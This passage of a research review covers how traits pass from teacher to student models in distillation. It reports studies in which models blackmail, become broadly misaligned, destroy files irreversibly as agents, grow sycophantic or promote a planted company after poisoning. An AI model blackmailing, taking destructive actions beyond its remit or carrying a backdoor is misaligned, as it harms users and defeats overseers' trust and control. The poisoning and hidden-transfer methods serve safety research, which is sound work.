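Nearly every subset of Gemini answers that the researchers tried affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the data, was enough to increase it. These were prompts that either Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. For date confusion, none of the other subsets mattered more than their size would suggest.

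The researchers guessed which subsets to test, and most of their guesses were not obvious. For example, few people trying to prevent blackmail would start with role-play.

### The same traits in open models

Conmy tried to reproduce these results with models that anyone can download. He did the work independently of any employer, but the replication isn't fully separate from the original work because he is a research engineer on the same Google DeepMind team. The teacher models answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used for Olmo, and he trained the student models on the answers using LoRA adapters. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher.

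In the experiment on negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. Conmy removed all 1,011 examples that a judge model rated 1 out of 10 or higher for negative emotion. The student still expressed more negative emotion than a control student taught by a Llama model, although much less than Gemma did. Combining several rounds of judging removed 1,988 examples but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs.

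One possible explanation was that the student had learned to identify itself as Gemma and was reproducing the behaviour Gemma is known for. To test this, Conmy removed all answers that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion, so the trait did not depend on the name in this case.

The teacher for blackmail was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. The Qwen base model learned almost none of this behaviour. But in Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger Nvidia model that had already been trained as an assistant, the blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%. With Nemotron before this training as the control, the gain is about (25.8 − 4.7)/(100 − 4.7), or 0.22. Unlike the Gemini student, Nemotron blackmailed far less than its teacher, so Google DeepMind's finding that students can exceed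 their teachers doesn't hold for blackmail in general.

Conmy reproduced the difference in effect between deleting examples and replacing them. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left the blackmail rate at 26.2%. Replacing their answers with ones from the assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B reduced it to 8.7%.

Replacement has its own risk, which Conmy's last experiment illustrates. The same Qwen assistant that helped to reduce blackmail denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions on sensitive Chinese topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Conmy trained a small Llama base model on the assistant's answers to the general prompts, after removing the 4 of 20,000 examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive to China. The student still denied around 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before this training.

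Fine-tuning itself may explain some of that increase, because a base model that has never learned to answer questions is a poor control for one that has. The result still depended heavily on the teacher. When Conmy added 660 questions about China, the denial rate fell to about 5% with honest answers from Gemma 3 and rose to 48% with Qwen's answers. He adds that some of the censorship may have come through general political content, which the filter did not target.

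### A censored teacher whose student was not censored

A month after the Gemini study, the San Francisco company CTGT reported the opposite result for censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They then tested whether the student had become reluctant to discuss subjects sensitive in China.

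A model can give poor answers about Tiananmen Square because it avoids massacres in general. Yu and colleagues therefore paired each question about China with a similar one about another country. For instance, they paired the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. DeepSeek blamed the Chinese famine on the weather and agricultural mismanagement and gave no death toll. For the Ukrainian famine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. Four judge models from different American companies scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100, and the difference in scores within each pair measured how selective the censorship was.

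The table gives average scores for the 76 pairs on core political topics. The gap is an average over only the pairs where both answers were valid, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the two columns.

| Model | China questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before this training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
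| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The clean control is the version that Yu and colleagues taught with its own corrections. Against that control, the DeepSeek-taught student's gain is (−1.39 − 0.26)/(45.45 − 0.26), or about −0.04, which is effectively zero. Another 76 pairs covered politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at banks in Henan. Across all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32.02 points and the student's was 2.58, slightly below the untrained model's.

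CTGT has a commercial interest in this result. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, it sells distilled models, and its founder, Cyril Gorlla, said that fears of inherited censorship make financial and other regulated firms hesitant. However, the models it sells do not use Chinese teachers, and CTGT has published its questions, scoring rules and code. Semafor also says the test covered only one pair of models and did not show why the censorship did not pass.

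The training data also covered only finance and included nothing sensitive to China, according to CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. When the student made a mistake, the system inserted a hint at that point and trained the student on about the next 100 tokens of the corrected answer. A reader who quoted CTGT's write-up said there were 220 training prompts and 176 examples. At 100 tokens each, those examples total about 17,600 tokens, perhaps the length of a few book chapters.

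Accounts differ on how much of this text DeepSeek wrote. Yu and colleagues refer to training on DeepSeek's continuations. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a software vendor's summary of the research, says DeepSeek wrote only the short hints and the student wrote the continuations. If Penligent's account is right, very little of DeepSeek's writing reached the student.

The test in cgorlla's post was reasonable, even though several readers thought it obvious that training on finance wouldn't teach censorship, because Conmy's Llama student apparently picked up censorship from data in which a classifier found almost nothing about China. But the test covered only a small amount of narrow training, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a firm trained a general assistant on thousands of complete DeepSeek answers.

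### What could reconcile the results

Gorlla's explanation is that DeepSeek and GPT-OSS started from different weights, and that research on subliminal learning predicts no transfer in such cases. This can't be sufficient, because the Gemini teacher and student also started from different weights, as did every pair in Conmy's experiments, and several of those pairs passed on a trait.

The amount and breadth of the teacher's writing seem more important. Google DeepMind and Conmy trained on 10,000 or 20,000 complete answers to all kinds of questions, which contain many signs of the teacher's general manner. CTGT, by contrast, trained on short corrections to financial calculations.

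The student's earlier training may also matter. GPT-OSS was already a finished assistant with established behaviour. The Gemini, Qwen and Llama students that picked up traits had little or no training beyond pretraining, and were learning how to behave as assistants from the teacher's answers.

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026) supports both points to some extent. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 everyday answers from various teachers, after removing any that named a model or its maker, and then asked the fine-tuned models who they were. The base version of Olmo 3 32B identified itself as Claude 2.8% of the time after training on answers written by people, and 52.8% of the time after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think that pretraining data now includes so much text by and about chatbots that models associate a writing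 style with a name. When they rewrote Claude's answers in "caveman" English, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models they tested.

Models already trained as assistants were less consistent. Some changed a lot, while GPT-OSS, the family CTGT's student belongs to, only became more likely to call itself GPT. A student could also take on its teacher's name without taking on its opinions. A large Qwen assistant called itself Claude 40.3% of the time when trained on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% when trained on human answers. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, whereas Claude had called the island's status complex and contested. These results are exploratory, with one training run per condition and 22 questions about identity.

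But earlier assistant training isn't a reliable defence. Nemotron models hardly changed their identity in these tests, yet in Conmy's experiment a Nemotron model learned from Gemma to blackmail. A student can apparently resist one of its teacher's traits and pick up another.

The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which factor explains their different results. CTGT plans to repeat its test with a Chinese student model such as Qwen, which would show whether a more closely related student inherits more. Training GPT-OSS-120B on 20,000 complete DeepSeek answers to general questions would better test whether the narrow data kept the censorship out.

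## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

The students in the previous section learned from ordinary prose, which may have contained traces of their teachers' traits that the filters missed. Lists of three-digit numbers leave far less room for such traces. Yet a language model can pick up a preference for owls from these lists if they were written by a copy of the same model that has that preference. This is called subliminal learning. Where it happens, a firm can't make a safe specialist just by cleaning up the parent's output.

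### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made the teacher and the student from the same model. They gave the teacher a trait, either by instructing it to love owls or by fine-tuning it, and then had it do an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They threw away every answer that broke a strict format, leaving only numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the numbers without the owl instruction, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

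They compared this student with the original model and with a control student trained on numbers that the original model wrote with no instruction about animals. Calculating gain requires the comparison with the control student.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the main result for GPT-4.1 was that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. If the teachers always named their favourite, the gain was at least (60 − 12)/(100 − 12), or about 0.55, which is close to the gain in the first generation of Vo's owl lineages.

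Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on quite different subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues had misaligned teachers write number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In another test, a misaligned teacher wrote its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and contained nothing harmful. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Preferences for particular animals and trees passed through computer code as well.

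To look for signs of the traits that the filters might have missed, the researchers asked language models to search the data, put the data in a model's prompt to see if it would pick up the trait that way, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found anything. There is better evidence from training different student models, because numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls, a different model should have been able to learn the preference from them.

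GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier weights. The *Nature* version therefore says the two base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

### Why imitation can carry more than its content

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. In a toy example, a program has two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. Its preference for Acme is u + v, and when asked for a number, it writes 3u + v. Training one copy, the teacher, to prefer Acme raises both weights to 1, so its preference becomes 2 and it writes 4. An untrained copy still writes 0.

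Suppose we now train the copy to write 4, without teaching it anything about suppliers. Its number depends three times as strongly on u as on v, so a training step moves u three times as far. If u rises to 0.6 and v to 0.2, the copy's preference for Acme becomes 0.8.

With a different formula for the number, the copy's preference for Acme could still rise or stay the same, but it couldn't fall. If the program wrote u − 2v, the teacher would write −1. Training the copy towards −1 would lower its u slightly and raise its v by twice as much, so its preference for Acme would still go up. If the program wrote u − v, the teacher and the copy would both write 0, and the copy would learn nothing.

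The general argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let d be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the fresh copy's by about Jd. A small training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, and the agreement between this change and the teacher's is

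(student's change) · (teacher's change) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. So if the teacher acquired its trait through a small step of ordinary gradient descent, a small enough step of imitation on any data can't make the student worse at what the teacher was trained to do.

This guarantee depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. Suppose the student starts with u = 3 and v = −3 instead, so it has no preference for Acme and writes 6. Training it towards the teacher's 4 with the same step size lowers u to 2.7 and v to −3.1, which gives it a slight preference against Acme.

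The theorem also covers only one training step. Real training takes many, and after the first the student is no longer at the shared starting point. The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so the effect might be too small to notice. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, so it doesn't cover a teacher that was only instructed to love owls, because the instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights.

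Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on a digit, it then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, with a range of 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

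At each step, the researchers compared the direction in which imitation changed the weights with the direction that would have improved digit reading. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but they agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed that slight agreement from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well. So in this network, the whole effect came from very small improvements in digit reading that accumulated over many steps.

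### What carries the trait?

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how this works in language models. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that traits pass through entangled tokens. A model calculates the probabilities of all tokens from the same internal quantities, so raising the probability of "owl" can also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". A teacher that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would develop a stronger preference for owls. If so, removing the entangled numbers should stop the transfer. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference still passed when Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained students only on tokens that were not entangled.

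Schrodi's team looked instead at the few places where a teacher that favours owls would write a different next digit from one that favours cats. They called these divergence tokens. Ignoring them during training removed most of the transfer. This shows where the signal is but doesn't explain why learning the owl teacher's digits there should make a student favour owls.

Blank and colleagues propose that the student picks up the trait by learning a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that can be added to a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. Adding it can shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards talking about cats. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector. The vector changes the model's answers about animals, but it also slightly changes which digits the model writes. A student that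 learns to reproduce those digits ends up with a similar vector, and so it also comes to prefer cats.

To test this, Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference in activations with and without the instruction. When they removed this vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, students trained on the teacher's numbers picked up almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector instead, students did pick it up. In trained students, undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the preference. Something else must account for the rest, and they don't claim a complete explanation.

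If this explanation is right, it should be possible to predict which traits will pass. The researchers tested this with 16 animals, steering an untrained model towards each. In Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for the animals that the model named more often under steering were generally more likely to pass to students (a correlation of 0.75). The model never named raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs under steering, and none of those preferences passed. The preference for peacocks, an apparent exception after two rounds of training on the data, passed after ten.

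The steering account also explains why the student needs the same base model as the teacher. Different models represent "cat" with different directions in their activations. Steering Qwen made it better at predicting numbers from a steered Qwen, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several explanations on the same students. For each of 30 colours, they trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured that colour, then measured how much more probable each of the 30 became as an answer. They did the same for cities, animals and trees. A measure based on steering correlated with the results at 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings, while two measures based on entangled tokens correlated at only −0.13 to 0.44.

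They also found that students often learned something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, the answer whose probability rose most was not the teacher's favourite. A test that covered only Acme could therefore miss a student's new preference for a similar supplier.

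A student may not inherit whether its teacher liked or disliked something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes students trained on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and much more often than the original model (8%). They seem to have inherited a tendency to think of cats more than a considered preference. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which was named as a favourite 65% of the time by students of a teacher that loved it and 3% of the time by students of one that hated it.

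### Is it only a product of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from training with LoRA, which adds thin tables to the model. The width of these tables is called the rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named a wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. The rank at which a preference passed most strongly also depended on the animal. It was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank.

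The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. The wolf students trained with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When the test omitted that prompt, the rank-32 student's rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, a wolf student reached 97.9%.

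Blank and colleagues also found that training all the weights of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models failed to raise a preference above its original level. Even with LoRA, they needed an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, to raise it. With plain gradient descent, very large updates to a few weights masked the signal. They mention another study in which plain gradient descent worked after tuning, but they couldn't reproduce that result.

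Whether subliminal learning appears depends on the animal, the rank and the prompt. The teams also disagree about which models show it. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did. These results could mean that the effect matters little outside the laboratory and poses little risk to a developer who trains all the weights.

The results may still matter in practice, because LoRA is how people make specialised models. Nief and colleagues note that it is common in commercial fine-tuning services, and Sharma and Mehta recommend it for specialised agents. Many specialised models also run with the same system prompt they were trained with, so the matched condition may be the usual one. Some of the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

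The effect can also occur without LoRA. Kitkana and Arora saw it in a digit network when they trained every weight. Blank and colleagues found that a student trained this way can still pick up its teacher's steering vector, but more weakly and less consistently than with LoRA. They suggest that the vector is then too weak to noticeably change the student's answers.

Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. The best learning rate (the size of the training steps) depends on an adapter's rank, so using one rate throughout can make some ranks look worse than they are. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore tunes the rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, and excludes rates that make the student's writing incoherent. If regularisation does amplify the effect, as the title claims, a narrow adapter may be just one of several training restrictions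 that do so. Fixed settings can also hide transfer. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses rank 8 for Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models, and Nief's results suggest that a test at that rank could miss a preference that passes only through a wider adapter.

The owl effect is fragile enough to be fairly called an artifact, but that is little reassurance to a firm that makes its specialised models with adapters.

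### Agents that delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used data that was more like the records of agent work developers actually collect than lists of random numbers are. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, such as removing a spam account. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "delete", "purge", "wipe" and "clean". They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In each task, it could either delete something or take a milder step, such as archiving it.

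The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks still reached 16.4%, so much of the increase was unrelated to the teacher's tendency to delete. The fine-tuned teachers all wrote very short plans that committed to one action immediately, and their students copied this habit, which sometimes led them to destroy things because they acted before investigating.

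A better control was a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its student reached 6.9%. The researchers then put the agents in a simulated environment where their commands took effect and they could look around before acting. There, 33.9% of the biased student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something. The rate was 11.2% for this control's student and 6.4% for the original model, so a good part of the effect remained under the stricter comparison.

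The size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers trained the main student three times, and its rates on the ambiguous tasks were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. In the second case, removing a single plan from the training data raised the rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. In a more realistic test on a standard set of command-line tasks, the student showed a different planted habit, giving everyone full access to a file, on only 2 of 26 tasks, which Dang and colleagues say could be noise.

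A second language model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and found one that the patterns had missed, but removing it did not reduce the transfer. A simple classifier could usually tell the biased teacher's plans from the control teacher's by their wording, so some signs remained. However, the actions in the biased teacher's plans were, if anything, milder than those in the control's, so a student that simply copied them should have become more careful.

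The filter may have passed on some information about the teacher's bias. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers', so some tasks vanished from the data. A reviewer who checked each remaining plan would find nothing wrong, because the clue would be in which plans were missing. For example, if a purchasing firm deletes every conversation in which Acme wins, the remaining conversations are mostly about goods that Acme doesn't sell, and this could affect what the child learns. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the data from larger models and transfer still occurred. A Qwen student with 14 billion weights acted destructively in 33.1% of trials, compared with 3.8% for the original model, and one with 32 billion did so in 22.8%, compared with 6.6%.

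When the instructions explicitly forbade destruction, the students almost always complied, with one exception at 14.1%. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about backdoors, but the teacher had learned its rule rather weakly, so a more strongly learned rule might still pass to students.

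### When the teacher only scores the student's words

DeepSeek merges its specialists by a form of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teachers score each token. This might seem safer than training on the teachers' text, since the student never reads anything the teachers wrote.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to behave badly in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and made students from the original, well-behaved model. One group of students learned from the teachers' finished answers, a second from the teachers' full probabilities for every possible next token in those answers, and a third by on-policy distillation. Before the first two groups trained on the teachers' answers to general requests, another model removed any harmful ones.

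For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the percentage of test answers that were coherent but harmful. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers averaged 83.3%. These tests had no students of clean teachers, so the gains are relative to the original model and may include some effect of training itself.

| What the student learned from | General requests | Gain | Mathematics problems | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
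| The teacher's finished answers | 57.6 | 0.66 | 25.6 | 0.25 |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5 | 0.85 | 31.8 | 0.33 |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own words | 67.2 | 0.79 | 24.5 | 0.23 |

With general requests, on-policy distillation passed on more of the fault than training on finished answers did. The researchers tested whether this was because the teacher strengthened the few harmful answers that the student already wrote. They removed such answers before training, keeping 80–85% of the total, and the student became just as misaligned. A token-by-token comparison gives the student far more information than a judge's single score for a whole answer.

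The general requests were for advice, criticism, tutoring and summaries, the same tasks the teachers did badly. Mild versions of the fault may well have passed the filter, so these results aren't subliminal learning in the strict sense. The results from the mathematics problems are closer to it. Students trained on those problems picked up much less of the fault, despite having about six times as many examples, but their rate of harmful answers still rose to roughly four times its original level. In a further test, students learned the teacher's probabilities for the problems' standard solutions, which the teacher hadn't written, and still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time.

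When a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, cleaning the text may do little to stop the teacher's faults from passing to the student. Askin and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-14B by varying which model wrote the training answers. Students of a teacher that was bad at medical tutoring gave harmful answers 52.8% of the time when that teacher had written the training answers, and 51.7% when a different faulty model had.

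### Between different models

Traits generally don't pass between unrelated models through number sequences, and the evidence that they pass between unrelated agents is weak. After Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on plans from the deletion-prone Llama, Qwen acted destructively in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2%. They had no control student for Qwen. In Llama, training on a harmless teacher's plans had raised the rate by 15.2 points, so Qwen's increase of 9.3 points could easily come from the habit of acting too soon.

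Broader text did carry traits between different models in the Gemini experiments and several of Conmy's. Steering vectors plausibly explain why. A vector for a trait affects the tone and choices in ordinary prose, which any model can learn from. It also has odd side effects on things like digits, which only a copy of the same model can learn from. Filtering the data down to numbers leaves only these side effects, while full answers keep much of the signal in tone and choices. If this is right, the transfer in the Gemini experiments was mostly ordinary learning from faint but meaningful signs, and choosing an unrelated teacher would not have prevented it.

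### How likely is this in ordinary training?

Because the two models need matching weights, a firm that trains a Llama model on Claude's answers has little reason to worry about hidden signals in numbers or code, but it still has to worry about what the answers contain. The cases that matter most here meet the condition automatically, because the developer makes a family of specialists from one base model and then uses some of them to teach others.

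Ordinary faults are probably too weak to pass as reliably as the planted ones. Cloud's owl teacher was instructed to favour owls, and Askin's teachers gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time. A parent that slightly prefers Acme has a much weaker bias. König's teachers passed on a smaller share of a mild alteration than of a strong one, and Blank's results suggest that a trait the model represents weakly may not pass at all. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues call the animal and tree preferences they tested simplistic.

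In Amjith's experiments, the effect grew with the amount of data. Training on 100,000 number sequences instead of 10,000 made students' internal representations of unrelated images shift nearly seven times as far towards the teacher's favourite thing. Commercial training sets can be much larger, but they usually mix material from many sources, and these experiments did not test how much this dilutes the effect.

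On this evidence, a strong, general fault, such as a readiness to give harmful advice, will probably pass in part to a specialist trained on filtered answers from its own base model, though how much is hard to predict. A slight preference for one supplier probably won't pass noticeably through unrelated data. It is much more likely to pass through purchasing conversations, where the teacher's choices are visible.

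All of these experiments cover a single generation, and researchers chose the trait, the data and the filter. A system that repeatedly made specialists from copies of itself and trained them on its own output would meet the matching-weights condition at the first step. The weights of later models would gradually diverge, but the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o suggests models can differ quite a lot and still pass on a preference.

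## When does a child show a fault more strongly than its parent?

In most distillation experiments with planted traits, such as the owl lineages and Askin's badly behaved teachers, the child showed less of the fault than its parent did. Imitation alone gives little reason to expect the child to show more of it. Suppose a parent always estimates Acme's delivery times two days too short. A child that learns from these estimates will make the same error, and extra examples will only teach it that error more precisely. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, proved a similar result for kernel methods, which are statistical models much simpler than language models. In the setting they analysed, the error of a student that matched a biased teacher stayed above a fixed level, however much data the student had.

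A child shows a fault more strongly than its parent only if something strengthens the fault as it passes between them. The most likely causes are the method that turns the parent's probabilities into text, a grader that selects among the parent's answers, and training data that is too narrow. The Acme figures below illustrate these causes and are not measurements.

### Keeping only the likeliest answer

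Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. A program can sample tokens at random or use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

Suppose a parent has to choose between Acme and an equally good rival, and gives Acme a probability of 60%. If it writes 1,000 training conversations by sampling from these probabilities, it chooses Acme in about 600 of them. If the developer keeps only the parent's most likely answer each time, all 1,000 conversations favour Acme, and the child can't learn from them that the parent gave the rival a probability of 40%. Many developers use a method between these two, sampling at a low temperature. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, Acme's probability becomes 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%.

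Greedy decoding can amplify a fault even when the favoured answer has less than half the probability. With ten equivalent suppliers, a parent might give Acme a 19% probability and each of the others 9%. Greedy decoding then picks Acme every time. If a clean control picks Acme in 10% of cases, the gain is (100 − 10)/(19 − 10), which is 10. But greedy decoding can also remove a fault: if the parent gives Acme 40% and a single rival 60%, Acme never appears in the data.

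Some of this amplification depends on how the parent is tested. If a firm already runs the parent with greedy decoding, the parent chooses Acme every time, so a child that does the same has not amplified the fault. A fair comparison uses the same decoding method for both models.

### Selecting with a biased grader

Developers often have a parent write several answers to each question and keep the one that a grader scores highest, a method called best-of-N. Suppose 10% of the parent's answers contain a fault and the grader always scores a faulty answer above a clean one. If the parent writes four answers to each question, the chance that all four are clean is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so 34% of the kept answers contain the fault. With sixteen answers per question, 81% of the kept answers would contain it.

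A real grader's bias is usually weaker. If it chooses between two answers and picks the faulty one in 60% of pairs where only one is faulty, the share of faulty answers rises only from 10% to 11.8%. A grader that always picks clean answers when choosing among four would keep a faulty one only if all four were faulty, which happens once in 10,000 times.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this effect:

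change in the fault's rate = N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹)

Here N is the number of answers the grader chooses from, g is 1 if an answer is faulty and 0 if it is clean, and U is the share of the parent's answers that score no higher than that answer. The covariance is positive if faulty answers are concentrated near the top of the grader's scores. In the example with four answers it is about 0.061, so the fault rate rises by 4 × 0.061, or about 24 percentage points, from 10% to 34%. As N grows, the highest scores matter more. A grader that gives clean answers higher scores on average can therefore still amplify a fault if a few faulty answers get exceptionally high scores.

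Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They used a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they then applied best-of-N to a model's ordinary replies, sycophancy increased with N on those questions and decreased on the rest.

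The same grader can amplify a fault on some questions and reduce it on others, and an average over all questions could hide both effects. This experiment measured the selected answers without training a child on them. However, a model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. OpenAI's reward for a playful style seems to have favoured mentions of goblins in a similar way.

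### Training on too narrow a set of examples

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 examples used to fine-tune a parent promote Acme. The parent learns to promote Acme in 70% of its purchasing advice but rarely does so elsewhere, because thousands of its examples show good answers that don't mention the company. It then writes 5,000 purchasing conversations to train a child, and 3,500 of them promote Acme. That is 70% of the child's examples, compared with 0.5% of the parent's. Even if the child promotes Acme no more often than its parent in purchasing advice, it may do so more often in answers to other questions, such as those about travel insurance, because it has seen far less evidence that the promotion doesn't belong there.

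The proportion of model-written text in the training data should therefore matter. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this proportion when they fine-tuned models on a mixture of real and model-written data. They found that inherited bias harmed performance on tasks directly related to the bias, but this doesn't establish that the children were more biased than the model that wrote the data.

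### Poisoned teachers

Poisoning means adding doctored examples to a model's training data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used it to plant biases in a teacher, which they then compared with its students. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the teacher, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. A few of the examples advertised a fictitious company called Gibble. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, and they trained the student, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, on those answers.

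The targeted version used 25 examples containing advertising, or 0.25% of the teacher's data, and was meant to make the advertising appear only in summaries of product reviews. The untargeted version used 50 examples and was meant to make advertising appear in as many tasks as possible. Teachers and students made without poisoned examples never advertised Gibble, so the gain is the student's rate divided by the teacher's.

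The table gives the percentage of answers that contained advertising, with the teacher's rate first and the student's second. The top row is an average of three runs. The last two columns come from the untargeted version.

| Teacher and student | The targeted task | Tasks in the student's training | Tasks neither model trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B → Gemma 2 2B | 69.4 → 76.9 | 69.2 → 73.6 | 5.6 → 33.4 |
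| Qwen2 14B → Qwen2 7B | 93.2 → 95.6 | 63.2 → 74.2 | 1.6 → 38.0 |
| Qwen2 14B → Gemma 2 2B | 93.2 → 97.2 | 63.2 → 69.4 | 1.6 → 46.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 55.6 → 74.6 | 70.8 → 79.4 | 4.4 → 44.8 |

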